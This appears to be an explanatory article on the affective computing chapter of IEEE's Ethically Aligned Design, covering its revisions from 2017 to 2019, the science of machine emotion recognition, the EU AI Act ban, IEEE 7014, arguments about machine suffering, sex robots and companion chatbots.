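# The Affective Computing Chapter of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design

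## What the chapter is, who wrote it and how it changed

Affective computing is computing that senses, interprets, simulates or influences human emotion. An affective system is any program or robot that does any of these things. For example, a camera above a shop shelf senses emotion when its software sorts shoppers' faces into pleased, bored or annoyed. A tutoring robot simulates emotion when it smiles at a right answer and lowers its voice after a wrong one.

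*Ethically Aligned Design* is a set of ethical recommendations on AI and robots, which it calls autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS). Volunteer experts wrote it under the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. The Initiative is a programme of the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a worldwide professional body for engineers. The Initiative's stated mission is to educate, train and empower technologists to put ethical considerations first. The document's first draft, of December 2016, had no chapter on emotion. Version 2, the public discussion draft of December 2017, added *Affective Computing* along with new chapters on policy, classical ethics, mixed reality and well-being. The chapter's committee revised it for the First Edition of 2019.

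In both versions, the committee gives some background on each issue, then its recommendations, then further reading. It called its proposals "candidate recommendations" in 2017 and "recommendations" in 2019. The First Edition has twelve issues in five sections, whose titles changed as follows.

| Version 2 (2017) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|
| Systems Across Cultures | Systems Across Cultures |
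| When Systems Become Intimate | When Systems Care |
| System Manipulation/Nudging/Deception | System Manipulation/Nudging/Deception |
| Systems Supporting Human Potential (Flourishing) | Systems Supporting Human Potential |
| Systems with Their Own Emotions | Systems with Synthetic Emotions |

The committee changed the title "When Systems Become Intimate" to "When Systems Care" as it ruled sex robots out of scope and turned to robots that look after children, adults and the elderly. The revision is also more tentative about effects. In 2017 the committee warned that long-term contact with culturally insensitive machines "could alter the way people interact in society", but in 2019 it wrote that nobody yet knows whether this is so.

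### The premise

Both versions start from the claim that emotion does not impede rationality and is arguably integral to it. Emotions evolved as a means of satisficing, which is doing what needs to be done with the time and information available. People also use emotion to coordinate with one another, which leaves them open to good and bad emotional influence. The committee concluded that artefacts could harm people by amplifying or damping their emotional experience, and in 2019 it added "altering" to the list.

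If emotion is part of how people decide, as the first step holds, then a machine that works on a user's feelings also affects their decisions, which strengthens the case for rules. The committee cites no source for this premise in its opening text. It also makes a bolder claim there, that drives and emotions coordinate action even in species without a nervous system, but none of the recommendations depends on it.

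The premise does not establish which emotional effects are harmful. Horror games, for example, amplify fear, and players pay for that effect. One public commenter made this point.

### The committee and its authority

The First Edition lists twenty-one committee members. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was founding co-chair. The other co-chairs were Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, and John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University.

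Several members had a commercial or scholarly stake in the questions. Rosalind Picard, who directs affective computing research at the MIT Media Lab, co-founded Affectiva, which sells emotion-reading software, and Empatica, which sells wearable sensors. Cynthia Breazeal, also of the Media Lab, founded Jibo, the maker of a social robot for the home. Arkin had published on how robots might usefully deceive people, and he wrote or co-wrote all four items that both versions list as further reading on deception. Other members were sceptical. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University had written on the dangers of one-sided emotional bonds with social robots, and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, had long criticised robot companions for the elderly.

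Because of this mixture, the committee knew the products as well as the objections to them, and some members were recommending rules for their own industry or field. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer who commented on version 2 as a whole, distrusted self-regulation in general and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased third-party checks.

The chapter is not binding. Version 2 carries a disclaimer that its recommendations are the informed opinions of committee members and do not represent a position or the views of IEEE. The First Edition has similar disclaimers in a separate note on how the volunteers prepared the document. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, took version 2 to be unofficial and asked whether IEEE meant to make it an official guideline. IEEE's standards association replied in an editorial note in *EADv2 Feedback* that the document was official, because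 an approved IEEE programme had produced it, but was not an approved position statement of IEEE as a whole.

Neither version is a standard. An IEEE standard states requirements, using the word "shall". A working group drafts it, a wider group votes on it and a board approves it, after which a manufacturer can claim that a product conforms. A recommended practice goes through the same process but gives advice, using "should". The chapter did not go through such a ballot, and it would be hard to test a product against much of it.

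Its wording is nonetheless strict in places, and Intel objected to such wording throughout the document. The company asked IEEE to avoid "must" and "shall", to present the recommendations as suggested best practice and to make any certification programme voluntary. The 2019 chapter only partly meets these requests. In 2017 the committee wrote that an external authority "must" approve a designer's reasons for building a deceptive system, and in 2019 it wrote that one "should" certify them. But in the 2019 chapter, intimate systems still "must not" contribute to stereotypes or inequality, and organisations still "must" value privacy.

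### What the public asked for

IEEE published the comments on version 2 as it received them. Several are about this chapter and can be compared with the 2019 text. The record does not include the committee's reasons for its changes, so a match between a comment and a revision does not show that the comment led to the revision.

The most detailed comments came from Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University who studies emotion-sensing technology. McStay doubted that amplifying or damping emotion was the main concern, since people who play games may enjoy that. He thought it was better to ask whether information about emotions is reliable and who controls it. The 2019 premise did not shift toward these questions.

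The texts are closer on consent. McStay asked that nobody collect data about emotions, even data that identify no one, without opt-in consent, which requires the person's express agreement first. This concern drew on a UK survey of 2,068 people. Averaged across the forms of emotion detection in the survey, 50.6% of respondents were "not OK" with it, 30.6% accepted it only if it was not personally identifiable, 8.2% accepted a link to identifiable information, and the rest did not know. Among those aged 18 to 24, 31.2% were "not OK" with it, compared with 62.2% of those over 65. The survey measured what people find acceptable, which is a reasonable basis for a consent rule but not evidence of harm.

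The 2019 chapter adds an opt-in rule for data that could reveal how an individual or group responds emotionally to a nudge. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers behaviour without removing options. The rule covers groups, as McStay wanted, but only data connected with nudging. McStay's rule would cover a shop that logged customers' moods only to measure satisfaction, but the committee's would not.

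Because the science of emotion is disputed, McStay also wanted to bar automated decisions that rely on it and harm a person. The 2019 First Edition has no such bar, although it added a looser restriction on machine decisions to the human potential section. The clearest overlap is in the further reading, where the edition added three of the four works McStay had cited, two of his own and one by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

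James Isaak, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, proposed two additions to the section on nudging and deception. One was a passage on systems that become addictive, whether or not their designers intend it. The other asked that influence and deception serve aims consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, especially when governments use them. Neither addition appears in the 2019 section. Isaak also criticised the committee's idea of permits for nudging systems, because developers who ignore the guidelines would not apply for them. Isaak suggested a registered trademark for compliant systems instead. Misusing the mark would be false advertising, and search engines could favour systems that carried it. The committee kept permits in 2019 and added "other certification" from governments or non-governmental organisations, which could include a trademark, although the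 section does not propose one.

The Faith and Science Forum of North Grenville, Ontario, wrote that the section on intimate systems considered only sexual uses, though "intimate" means much more than sexual. It said the title should be changed to say "sexually intimate". The committee instead dropped the sexual material and widened the section to include care. The Forum also suggested that machines should have a "servant demeanour", deferential and humble, but nothing of this appears in the revision.

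Four engineering students at the University of Virginia reviewed each of the 2017 recommendations on intimate systems. They mainly doubted that the recommendations were feasible. They argued that if customers want robots that embody sexist stereotypes, companies will supply them unless strict laws prevent it, and that some isolation from other people seems inevitable for a user who chooses a robot partner. But they supported disclaimers about the effect on human relationships. In 2019, the committee kept its recommendations against stereotyping and isolation. It also specified that designers might acknowledge such side effects "within a notice associated with the product", similar to the disclaimers the students supported.

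### The section on human potential

Most of the chapter concerns what an affective system does to its user. The section on human potential considers what happens to organisations and societies when people interact through such systems.

Its first issue is whether heavy use of A/IS makes organisations brittle. The committee bases its argument on empathy, which it defines as "the capacity to model the other's goals based on one's own". To collaborate, the parties must be alike enough to model each other's goals in this way. A benefits clerk who has filled in confusing forms can guess what an applicant is trying to achieve, and the two may find a solution that no manager had planned. If an employer replaces the clerk with software, it keeps the procedure its leaders foresaw but loses the chance to discover a better one.

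Four recommendations in the 2019 text follow from this:

- Workers should not always have to deal with one another through affective systems or other technology, which may filter out useful communication.
- Customers and other organisations should still have human points of contact.
- Organisations should keep a core network of human employees at every level of decision-making, even where A/IS are cheaper, more predictable and easier to control.
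- Management theorists should work out how to use these systems within the limits that human autonomy sets.

The third of these is the most demanding for an employer, because the committee accepts the usual reasons for automating and still recommends against full automation. It is also the vaguest. The committee does not say how large the core should be, or whether its members need the power to overrule a machine, so one supervisor per level might satisfy the wording. By comparison, a customer can check whether there is a human contact point by asking for one. The committee also gives little evidence for the third recommendation. In 2017 the only further reading for the issue was a book chapter by Bryson, and neither version gives an example of an organisation that automated and then proved brittle.

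In 2019 the committee added the argument that autonomy is a psychological need and that people without it fail to thrive, create and innovate. It also added a recommendation that designers support users' autonomy, sense of competence and meaningful relationships. These are the three basic needs in self-determination theory, an established account of human motivation. The revised reading list includes a 2018 paper by Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Richard Ryan on applying such ideas to digital products. Ryan is one of the theory's founders, and Calvo sat on the committee. The 2017 recommendations on this issue covered how organisations should deploy systems, and the new one extends the section to what engineers should build.

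The second issue is what happens when AI gives people much more information about one another. Drawing on theoretical biology, the committee expects more communication to increase investment in the group, possibly at the expense of individual autonomy. In its examples, parents may monitor their children more closely, people may keep opinions to themselves for fear of surveillance, and customers may do a company's data entry in return for lower prices, which could reduce tax revenue. The biological source is a 2006 paper in *Science* on cooperation in animal reproduction, a subject far removed from social media or smart speakers, so the argument depends more on the examples than on the theory. The committee also became more cautious, changing the "severe and possibly rapid loss in individual autonomy" of 2017 to a possible "change in human autonomy" in 2019.

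The remedy hardly changed. Organisations, including governments, must put a high value on privacy and autonomy, and must restrict the amount and age of the data they hold on individuals, though the committee sets no retention period. The limit on age addresses the worry, stated in the 2019 text, that someone will use a person's old statements against them after circumstances have changed. The committee also asks that education encourage individuation, the development of a distinct personal identity, and in 2019 it added that education should cover the proper uses and limits of A/IS.

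The last issue concerns unforeseen effects on well-being. A/IS can speak natural language, move like people and express a humanlike identity. The further reading includes a 2005 study finding that infants of six and a half months attribute goals to a humanoid robot's motion. A second group of Virginia students asked for more discussion of how far a design may go in passing for human. The 2019 text adds that these systems "are not, and should not be regarded as, human", but it sets no limit for designers.

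In both versions the committee recommends continuing research across disciplines. In 2017 it also warned against paranoia and against treating correlation as causation. The 2019 version replaces that warning with two demands on the systems, that they give explanations on request and that their design be restricted "to avoid machine decisions that may alter a person's life in unknown ways". Engineers can build the explanations, but the restriction is harder to apply because designers can't identify unknown effects in advance.

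## Systems that read and display emotion

The chapter opens with the problem that a machine that reads or shows emotion depends on social conventions, which differ from place to place. In version 2, the committee advised designers to study a community's norms before introducing an affective system there, and IEEE's 2019 text keeps that advice.

### Adapting to a culture

The recommendations cover small talk, personal space, eye contact, gestures and facial expressions. Some communities regard small talk as friendly and others as insincere. A machine that stands too close may seem hostile or sexual, so under the 2019 text, systems should learn to negotiate explicit or implicit consent before they cross a person's limits. Direct eye contact suits some interactions and causes misunderstandings in others. A thumbs-up signals approval in many countries but is an insult in some.

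The advice on facial expressions changed the most. In 2017 the committee called it "tempting" to build systems that recognise and display expressions, but warned that expressions may not be universal and that software trained on one culture's faces may fail in another. The 2019 text repeats the warning but treats the problem as one that good engineering can solve, adding that well-developed systems "will be able to recognize, analyze, and even display" the expressions a culture requires.

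The committee's solution is the cultural "add-on", a set of local conventions that engineers can switch on or off. A hotel robot could use the same navigation software everywhere but greet guests from a different distance in Osaka than in Naples. Add-ons suit conventions that someone can list in advance, but they work less well for people who do not follow the local ones, such as some migrants or teenagers. The committee does not say whether an add-on should describe a country, a community or one person.

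The evidence behind these rules is thin. Much of the further reading is advice for business people and travellers, including a *Huffington Post* article on gestures to avoid. A more substantial source, a 2016 news story in *Science*, covers research in which Trobriand Islanders, of Papua New Guinea, tended to see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful.

The committee also worried that affective systems could change people's norms. People learn norms partly by mirroring others, and some machine learning systems mirror people, so each may change the other. Version 2 gives the example of children who pick up values from a machine that differ from those of their community. Both versions recommend long-term studies that measure changes in habits, norms and principles, and the 2019 text recommends involving several disciplines and methods. It also says that those who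 deploy affective systems should learn to detect and mitigate harmful influence, and that it should always be possible to shut down a harmful system.

Such studies are hard to do well because norms change for many reasons. Researchers would need measurements from before the machines arrived and from a similar community without them. A system that adapts by copying its users may also entrench a habit they would otherwise have dropped, and a study that looked only for change would miss that effect.

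### Adapting to discriminatory norms

Version 2 covers ethical values as well as manners. It says a system should detect how societal values evolve and adapt "its current ethical values" to agree with other people's. The First Edition instead says that systems will adapt to their users' norms "where appropriate".

A clinic might use a reception robot in a town where staff customarily speak to a woman's husband rather than to her. Under the 2017 wording, the robot should detect that its values differ from those of the people around it and adopt theirs. It would then direct questions about a woman's health to her husband, and nothing in the culture section would prevent this. Version 2 bars only intimate systems from contributing to sexism, so that rule would not apply to a reception robot.

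The 2019 wording allows the robot to refuse, since a designer could argue that adapting would be inappropriate here. But it provides no test for what is appropriate and doesn't specify who decides. It also leaves open whose norms count, because the woman is a user too and may reject the custom. The rule against contributing to gender or racial inequality still covers only intimate systems. A designer would have to look outside the chapter for a limit, most obviously to the First Edition's general principles, which begin with human rights.

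The committee was reluctant to set a limit because developers' values will often differ from those of the people who use their products, and a company that overrides local custom may impose its own values instead. The committee could have met this concern by separating conventions from entitlements. A robot can adopt the local greeting distance without harming anyone, but it should not adopt a local rule about who gets to answer questions about their own body. Some norms involve both, such as an expectation that only women lower their eyes, and for these the designer needs to ask whom the custom disadvantages.

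### Can a machine tell what someone feels?

By 2019, companies and schools were already using machine readings of emotion. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies and civil society groups, described shops that chose advertisements by shoppers' moods, schools that quantified pupils' joy and engagement, and employers that assessed job applicants' emotional reactions in video interviews.

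The committee's recommendations imply that emotion sensing is acceptable if designers tune it to the culture. Critics answer that faces do not reliably show emotion, so no tuning can make the inference reliable. Many developers accept that a face alone is weak evidence, but argue that a system can be reliable if it combines facial expressions with voice, words and context. The critics and these developers disagree about whether a stable signal of emotion remains once the culture and the situation are known.

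The main critical work is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues. It examined how people move their faces during emotional episodes and what observers infer from faces, focusing on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It drew on studies of adults in developed countries and in small, remote societies, of infants and children, and of people blind from birth. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, the review covered more than 1,000 published findings.

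The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* sets out four tests that a scowl must pass to count as a sign of anger. People must scowl whenever they are angry (reliability) and rarely otherwise (specificity). Both patterns must hold across studies and populations (generalisability), and the person must actually be angry (validity). Barrett and colleagues found that people make the expected faces more often than chance, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from them.

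Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35%, but that figure includes partial scowls. Either rate is a problem for software that reads every scowl as anger. Suppose a camera observes an office worker at 1,000 moments and the worker is angry at 100 of them. At the 25% rate, the worker scowls at 25 of the angry moments. If the worker also scowls at 5% of the other 900, perhaps in concentration, that adds 45 scowls. The software would be wrong about 45 of the 70 scowls and would miss three-quarters of the angry moments. The 10% and 5% rates are invented, but the calculation shows that the link between scowling and anger can be well above chance and still be a poor basis for judging one person.

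Scientists disagree about why expressions vary so much. Barrett and colleagues describe a basic-emotion approach in which each emotion has a typical facial pattern that people modify to follow social rules or hide their feelings. If that is right, a system given those rules might be able to correct for them, and cultural tuning could work. Other theories treat the variation as part of the expression. On these theories, an angry person may scowl, smile or keep a blank face, depending on which helps in the situation, so there is no underlying pattern to recover. Cultural tuning also does not address variation within a culture, and the review found that expressions vary even between people in the same situation.

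*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* supports the critics. The researchers used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. However, posed photographs leave out movement and real feeling.

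*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* provides better evidence for the developers. The experiment, conducted across North America, Europe and Japan, analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences, more than the six familiar categories would suggest. This indicates that faces carry some information about emotion in several cultures. But a real pattern across thousands of videos can still be too weak to show what an individual employee feels at a particular moment.

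### What the recent tests measured

Context alone can make a guess about emotion more accurate. Software that detects the loss of a day's work, for example, can guess without a camera that the user is angry. A good test of the developers' position would therefore check whether adding data from the face or voice improves on guesses made from context, judged against what people say they feel. Most tests use observers' judgements instead.

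El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how much this matters by training speech and text models on observers' ratings of English podcasts, then testing them on two other collections of recordings in which speakers had rated their own emotions. The ratings covered activation, from calm to excited, and valence, from negative to positive. The researchers scored agreement between the models' predictions and the ratings from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), with negative scores for disagreement.

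A system can agree with observers about how agitated a person is and still be almost no use for predicting how agitated that person feels. On unscripted monologues, the speech model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of activation but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. Human observers did no better at matching the speakers' ratings, scoring about −0.04. The models did better on valence, where most scored between about 0.26 and 0.34 against the speakers' ratings.

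In the same study, the best valence score on the monologues rose to 0.8 when speakers talked about something that mattered greatly to them, and fell to near zero when personal significance was low. This is somewhat encouraging for developers, because it means context can reveal when a signal is strong. But one language model both rated the significance and produced the 0.8 score, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its significance ratings by hand for obvious errors. The tests also used only English speech and no faces.

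Multimodal models, which process images or sound as well as text, still perform unevenly across cultures. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tested models in seven languages on situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures. The models were less accurate on items with images than on text-only items, and less accurate in Chinese, Japanese and Swahili than in English and Spanish. Models optimised for many languages performed more consistently, which suggests that training can narrow the gap.

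*ArtECulture* (2026) tested a version of the committee's add-on. It had multimodal models predict the emotions that people from different cultures associate with images, first without and then with written cultural knowledge. The added knowledge improved every model's accuracy, but the gain was large for Chinese, moderate for Arabic and marginal for English. The models probably already knew more about English-speaking cultures. Further training improved accuracy for all three. This is good evidence that tuning helps a model predict a culture's typical response to a picture, which is a different task from reading the feelings of a person in front of a camera.

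Other signals also have problems. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* tested three of Google's Gemini models in early 2025 and found that their performance depended on the type of signal and was biased towards positive emotions. Stronger models have appeared since.

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, against a human average of 56%. These tests describe situations in words and ask what someone probably feels or should do, so high scores do not establish that a model can read emotion in a person it observes. A model can correctly answer that people grieve after a loss without being able to tell whether a particular silent person is grieving.

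The evidence supports the critics' objection to judging individuals' emotions from their faces alone, and cultural tuning does not fix the problem. The developers may still be right, since context clearly helps in some cases. But nobody in these studies has shown a system that reliably reads felt emotion across cultures, so the well-developed systems the committee described in 2019 are a goal rather than an existing technology.

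### The European ban and the IEEE standard

The chapter does not ban any use of emotion sensing, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025. In other settings, the Act permits emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk and requires those who deploy it to inform the people exposed to it.

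The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. One is scientific and repeats the Barrett review's main criticisms almost exactly: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The other is the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can lose a job over a wrong reading and find it hard to refuse. The second reason better explains what the ban covers, because the scientific criticisms apply equally to reading customers' faces in a shop and to uses under the medical exception, which the Act allows. The argument from power would also still apply if the technology improved, since an employer that could read its workers' feelings accurately would have more power over them.

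The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so the European Commission's guidelines exclude software that analyses only the content of written text. The preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the definition does not cover a system that detects a drowsy pilot. Under the guidelines, for example, a call centre may track its customers' anger through their voices, but not its employees'.

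The EU ban only partly matches public opinion. Partnership on AI cites a UK survey in which just 4% approved of analysing job candidates' faces for mood and personality, a use the Act now prohibits. In a US survey, only 15% found it acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays, a use the ban does not cover. Because the US question was about facial recognition, some respondents may have been objecting to identification rather than emotion sensing.

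*Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) argues that the Act's definition leaves another gap because it reflects criticism of older systems that label emotions such as anger or joy. A newer system might adjust its replies to a user's voice without naming an emotion, and without its makers intending it to. The article proposes that voluntary ethical standards could give more detailed guidance on such cases.

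The main standard of this kind is IEEE 7014-2024, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. IEEE authorised the project in June 2019 and published the standard in June 2024. "Emulated empathy" refers to technology that appears to show human empathy. The standard covers systems that identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states, from development to decommissioning. It is broader than the EU definition because a system that only simulates emotion can fall under it.

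IEEE's working group describes the standard as a model for ethical considerations and practices in designing, creating and using such systems. It is meant to protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation and to promote human flourishing. While the group was still drafting, its chair, Ben Bland, said in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* that he wanted makers to explain how and why a system selects emotional data, models a person's state and acts on the result. He also said that emotional data are more intimate than names and addresses, and acknowledged that scientists still disagree about what an emotion is.

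How much cultural differences matter for an ethical standard remained an open question after publication. IEEE's *Ethics and Empathy-Based Human-AI Partnering* (2024) reports on two workshops in Tokyo that explored it. IEEE has since approved an extension, 7014.1, for AI companions and assistants.

Unlike the Act, IEEE 7014-2024 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires compliance. Good documentation would help a buyer or regulator find out that a system's readings are poor, but it would not make them accurate.

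### Can a machine suffer?

The chapter's last section covers synthetic emotion, which engineers build into a machine. The committee thought synthetic emotion could help people and machines work together, but feared that users would form excessive bonds, feel guilt or misplace their trust. In 2017 it argued that such responses would be mistaken because AI cannot coherently be made to suffer.

The committee argued that synthetic emotions, unlike evolved ones, can be compartmentalised or removed, so engineers could avoid any suffering at the design stage or take it out later. It therefore concluded that there is no coherent sense in which AI can be made to suffer, and that AI cannot bear moral agency or responsibility in the human sense. The 2019 text keeps the same reasoning but claims only that A/IS cannot be made to "suffer emotional loss".

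The conclusion does not follow, because a state that an engineer could remove may still be present. An anaesthetist can remove a patient's pain, but a patient who has had no anaesthetic is still in pain. The committee itself concedes that the state might exist when it writes "even if possible". The premise is also doubtful, because a modern neural network acquires most of its behaviour in training, and its makers may not know where a given state is or how to remove it.

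The argument is also mistaken in equating moral agency with moral standing. A moral agent can be responsible for what it does, while a being with moral standing matters for its own sake, so others can wrong it. Infants and many animals have standing without agency. So even if a machine could not be responsible for anything, others might still be able to wrong it.

Bryson, one of the co-chairs, published a stronger version of the case with Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), which the chapter lists as further reading. They argued against making machines legal persons because companies could use such machines to shield themselves from liability, and the people harmed might have no effective remedy. On this reading, "made to suffer" refers to punishment, and removability does matter here because a penalty will not deter a machine whose owner can switch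 off its aversion to penalties.

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), Bryson argued that people choose the moral status of machines, because they design both the machines and their own ethical systems. Bryson advised against building machines to which people would have obligations. This advice is about what engineers should do, and it leaves open that they could build a machine that suffers. The chapter's claim that the idea of such a machine is incoherent is much stronger.

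The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza gave perhaps the strongest reply to this kind of view in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), published before the chapter. They argued that if two beings deserve different moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain it. Artificial beings that could exist without differing from humans in any relevant way would therefore deserve similar consideration. Creating such beings would not reduce people's duties to them, and would probably increase those duties, as it does for parents.

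Bryson could accept much of this and still say that nobody should build such beings. Schwitzgebel and Garza nearly agree, since they advise against creating AI whose moral status is unclear. The disagreement is sharpest if someone builds one anyway. In Schwitzgebel and Garza's view, its makers would owe it care even if they could have designed it differently, while the chapter's argument implies that having had that choice would free them from the obligation.

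The committee's recommendation that commercial A/IS should not be legal persons does not depend on whether they can feel. Companies are legal persons although they feel nothing, and most legal systems protect animals from cruelty without making them legal persons.

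## Companion and intimate systems

People can become attached to machines that display emotion, even when they know these are machines. The chapter covers such attachments in its section on intimate systems, which dealt mainly with robot lovers in the 2017 version and with robot carers in the 2019 version. Most companions people use today are chatbots. The committee did not discuss these, but its recommendations fit them fairly well.

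### The committee's recommendations

In both versions, the committee says that intimate systems must not contribute to gender or racial inequality. Version 2 also lists sexism and negative body image stereotypes, which the 2019 text replaces with stereotypes in general and "the exacerbation of human misery". The older wording is easier to apply because a company can check whether all the female companions it sells are thin, young and submissive, but has no clear way to check whether they exacerbate misery.

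IEEE's First Edition (2019) also changed the rule that designers should not contribute to users' isolation. Version 2 (2017) referred to isolation "from other human companions", while the First Edition refers to isolation "from society". Someone who goes to work and chats to the neighbours, but has dropped every close friend for a chatbot, is isolated under the 2017 wording but arguably not under the 2019 wording.

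Designers must also acknowledge publicly that their products can disturb relationships between people. In 2017 the committee had in mind jealousy and disgust between partners, but in 2019 it wrote about users' attachments to the machine itself. The duty is only to give notice, so a company that knew its companion was breaking up marriages could comply by printing a warning.

Companies should not present a companion as a legal person or market it as a person. They should make its artificial nature as clear as possible, at least when they sell it and in its documentation. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, quotes the slogans of two companion apps. Replika's makers call it "the AI friend to fall in love with", which probably follows this rule because it identifies Replika as AI. Nomi's makers say that it has "a soul", which probably breaks the rule.

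The committee makes an exception for systems that have to be opaque in use, such as those for emotional therapy. In 2017 it said that "responsible parties" should still be able to inspect how such a system works. The 2019 text keeps the inspection but lets operators withdraw transparency "for operational needs", which a company could read as permission to withhold almost anything. Some exception makes sense, since a therapy program would do its job badly if it interrupted a patient talking about a death to explain its algorithm. But the committee does not say who the responsible parties are. It also leaves unclear whether a system may hide only its workings or also that it is a machine.

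The 2019 text names the sensitivity of data from intimate relationships as a concern, but none of the section's recommendations deals with it.

### Sex robots

In Version 2, the committee asked whether governments should ban sex robots or regulate them strictly. The products it described were expensive silicone dolls on metal skeletons, some with heating, sensors and rudimentary AI. The committee listed arguments that robots in the sex trade might spread fewer infections, reduce trafficking and let governments control prices and services. It also listed the risks that robots would normalise the sex industry, encourage men to treat women as objects and disrupt relationships.

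The chapter recommended "regulation, not a ban" for sex robots, in accordance with cultural norms. Its main reason was that a global ban was unlikely because a large market might already exist. That casts doubt on whether a ban would work but has no bearing on whether the robots are acceptable. The benefits were also speculative. Robots would reduce trafficking only if buyers used them in place of trafficked people, and if robots made buying sex seem more normal, demand for people might rise. The committee's discussion cites only a forecast about sex tourism in 2050.

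The committee's most contentious recommendation was to permit the controlled use of sex robots to treat sex offenders, if scientific studies proved that this could reduce reoffending. The robots could be used only for that purpose, under legal or medical supervision. The committee also said that nobody should build sex robots in ways that normalise paedophilia or rape. The two positions are just about compatible, because the robots would be used in supervised treatment rather than sold as consumer products. But researchers would have to give robots to offenders to find out whether the treatment works, and the committee did not say who could authorise that.

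The First Edition dropped most of this. An endnote puts intimate robots for therapeutic and personal use outside the document's scope, without giving a reason, and refers readers to a paper by Sullins, one of the co-chairs. The committee kept a recommendation that lawmakers reconsider the laws on personal imagery, now with caring systems in mind, but removed the rule against normalising rape and paedophilia. The 2019 chapter contains no specific prohibition on childlike sex robots, only a general instruction to respect local laws and mores.

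Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, rejected the whole approach. In a 2015 article included in version 2's reading list, she compared sex robots with prostitution, in which the buyer's wishes count and the seller's do not. Sex robots turn that relationship into a product, because they usually have a woman's body and have no wishes to consider. Her argument does not depend on whether the robots suffer or whether they reduce infections. It does assume either that users will come to disregard women's wishes too, which only studies of users could establish, or that acting out this disregard is wrong in itself.

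### Are one-sided bonds harmful?

The committee generally accepts companion systems with safeguards. The argument for safeguards over a ban is that these systems differ greatly. A ban aimed at an app that makes teenagers feel guilty for logging off would also take a robot seal away from someone with dementia, whereas a safeguard can target the harmful feature.

Critics object to the bond itself. Scheutz, who sat on the committee, argued in 2011 that people bond even with robots that weren't designed for it, such as vacuum cleaners, and that the robot has no feelings to return. Whoever controls the robot can then exploit the attachment, for example to sell things. The First Edition cites work by Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, on robots for children and the elderly. Turkle worries that companionship without the demands of friendship will lead people to expect less of one another. The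 robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe makes a related argument that social robots can only imitate reciprocity, so people who get used to them may lose a habit that friendships depend on.

Evidence could refute those predictions. Sparrow, another committee member, raised an objection that does not require evidence of harm. In a 2002 paper on robot pets for the elderly, Sparrow argued that the owner's happiness depends on a mistaken belief about the relationship, and that encouraging the mistake is wrong even if it makes the owner happier. The objection is much weaker when the owner knows the pet is a machine and enjoys it anyway.

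*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains how users correctly notice that a chatbot companion adapts to them, then mistakenly conclude that it cares. Over months of conversation, the user's memories and feelings change, while the language model stays the same. The companion adapts through changes to editable files that hold its persona and facts about the user, and the model processes this text afresh for each reply. Even a "good morning" that the user didn't prompt comes from a scheduling program that instructs the model to write one.

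The account shows how much power a company has over the relationship, since it can change the companion, but it doesn't follow that the bond is harmful. Replika removed its explicit features in 2023 after a backlash, according to slides on AI companions by Michael Robb. A user who regarded the app as a lover would have had no say in the change.

Defenders of companion systems point to people who have no one else. David Levy argued in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) that people already love their pets and grow attached to computers, so loving a robot is not a large step, and that many lonely people would be happier with a robot than without one. Current defenders similarly argue that people who turn to a chatbot at three in the morning often have no one else to talk to. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026), which draws on conversations with 30 people aged 14 to 22, describes some who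 turn to AI for emotional support before, or instead of, turning to people. It presents this in the context of strained mental health services. Thirty conversations cannot show how common the pattern is, but they suggest that a rule that simply removed chatbots would leave some young people with less support.

### Do companions isolate people?

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) finds that two-thirds of adults use them too, and that both groups turn to chatbots for companionship. In the United States, the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) reports that one in five teenagers say they spend at least as much time with AI companions as with friends. This may reflect isolation, but the figure doesn't show whether chatbots displaced these teenagers' friends or made up for having few.

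McStay and Bakir (2026), in *Do AI Companions Understand?*, surveyed 1,009 13- to 18-year-olds in the UK who had used AI companions, in November 2025. About 79% of the 1,279 teenagers they screened had used one, under a definition that included general chatbots. ChatGPT was the main one, used by 78%. The most common reason for use was advice, and only about 5% cited romance or sex.

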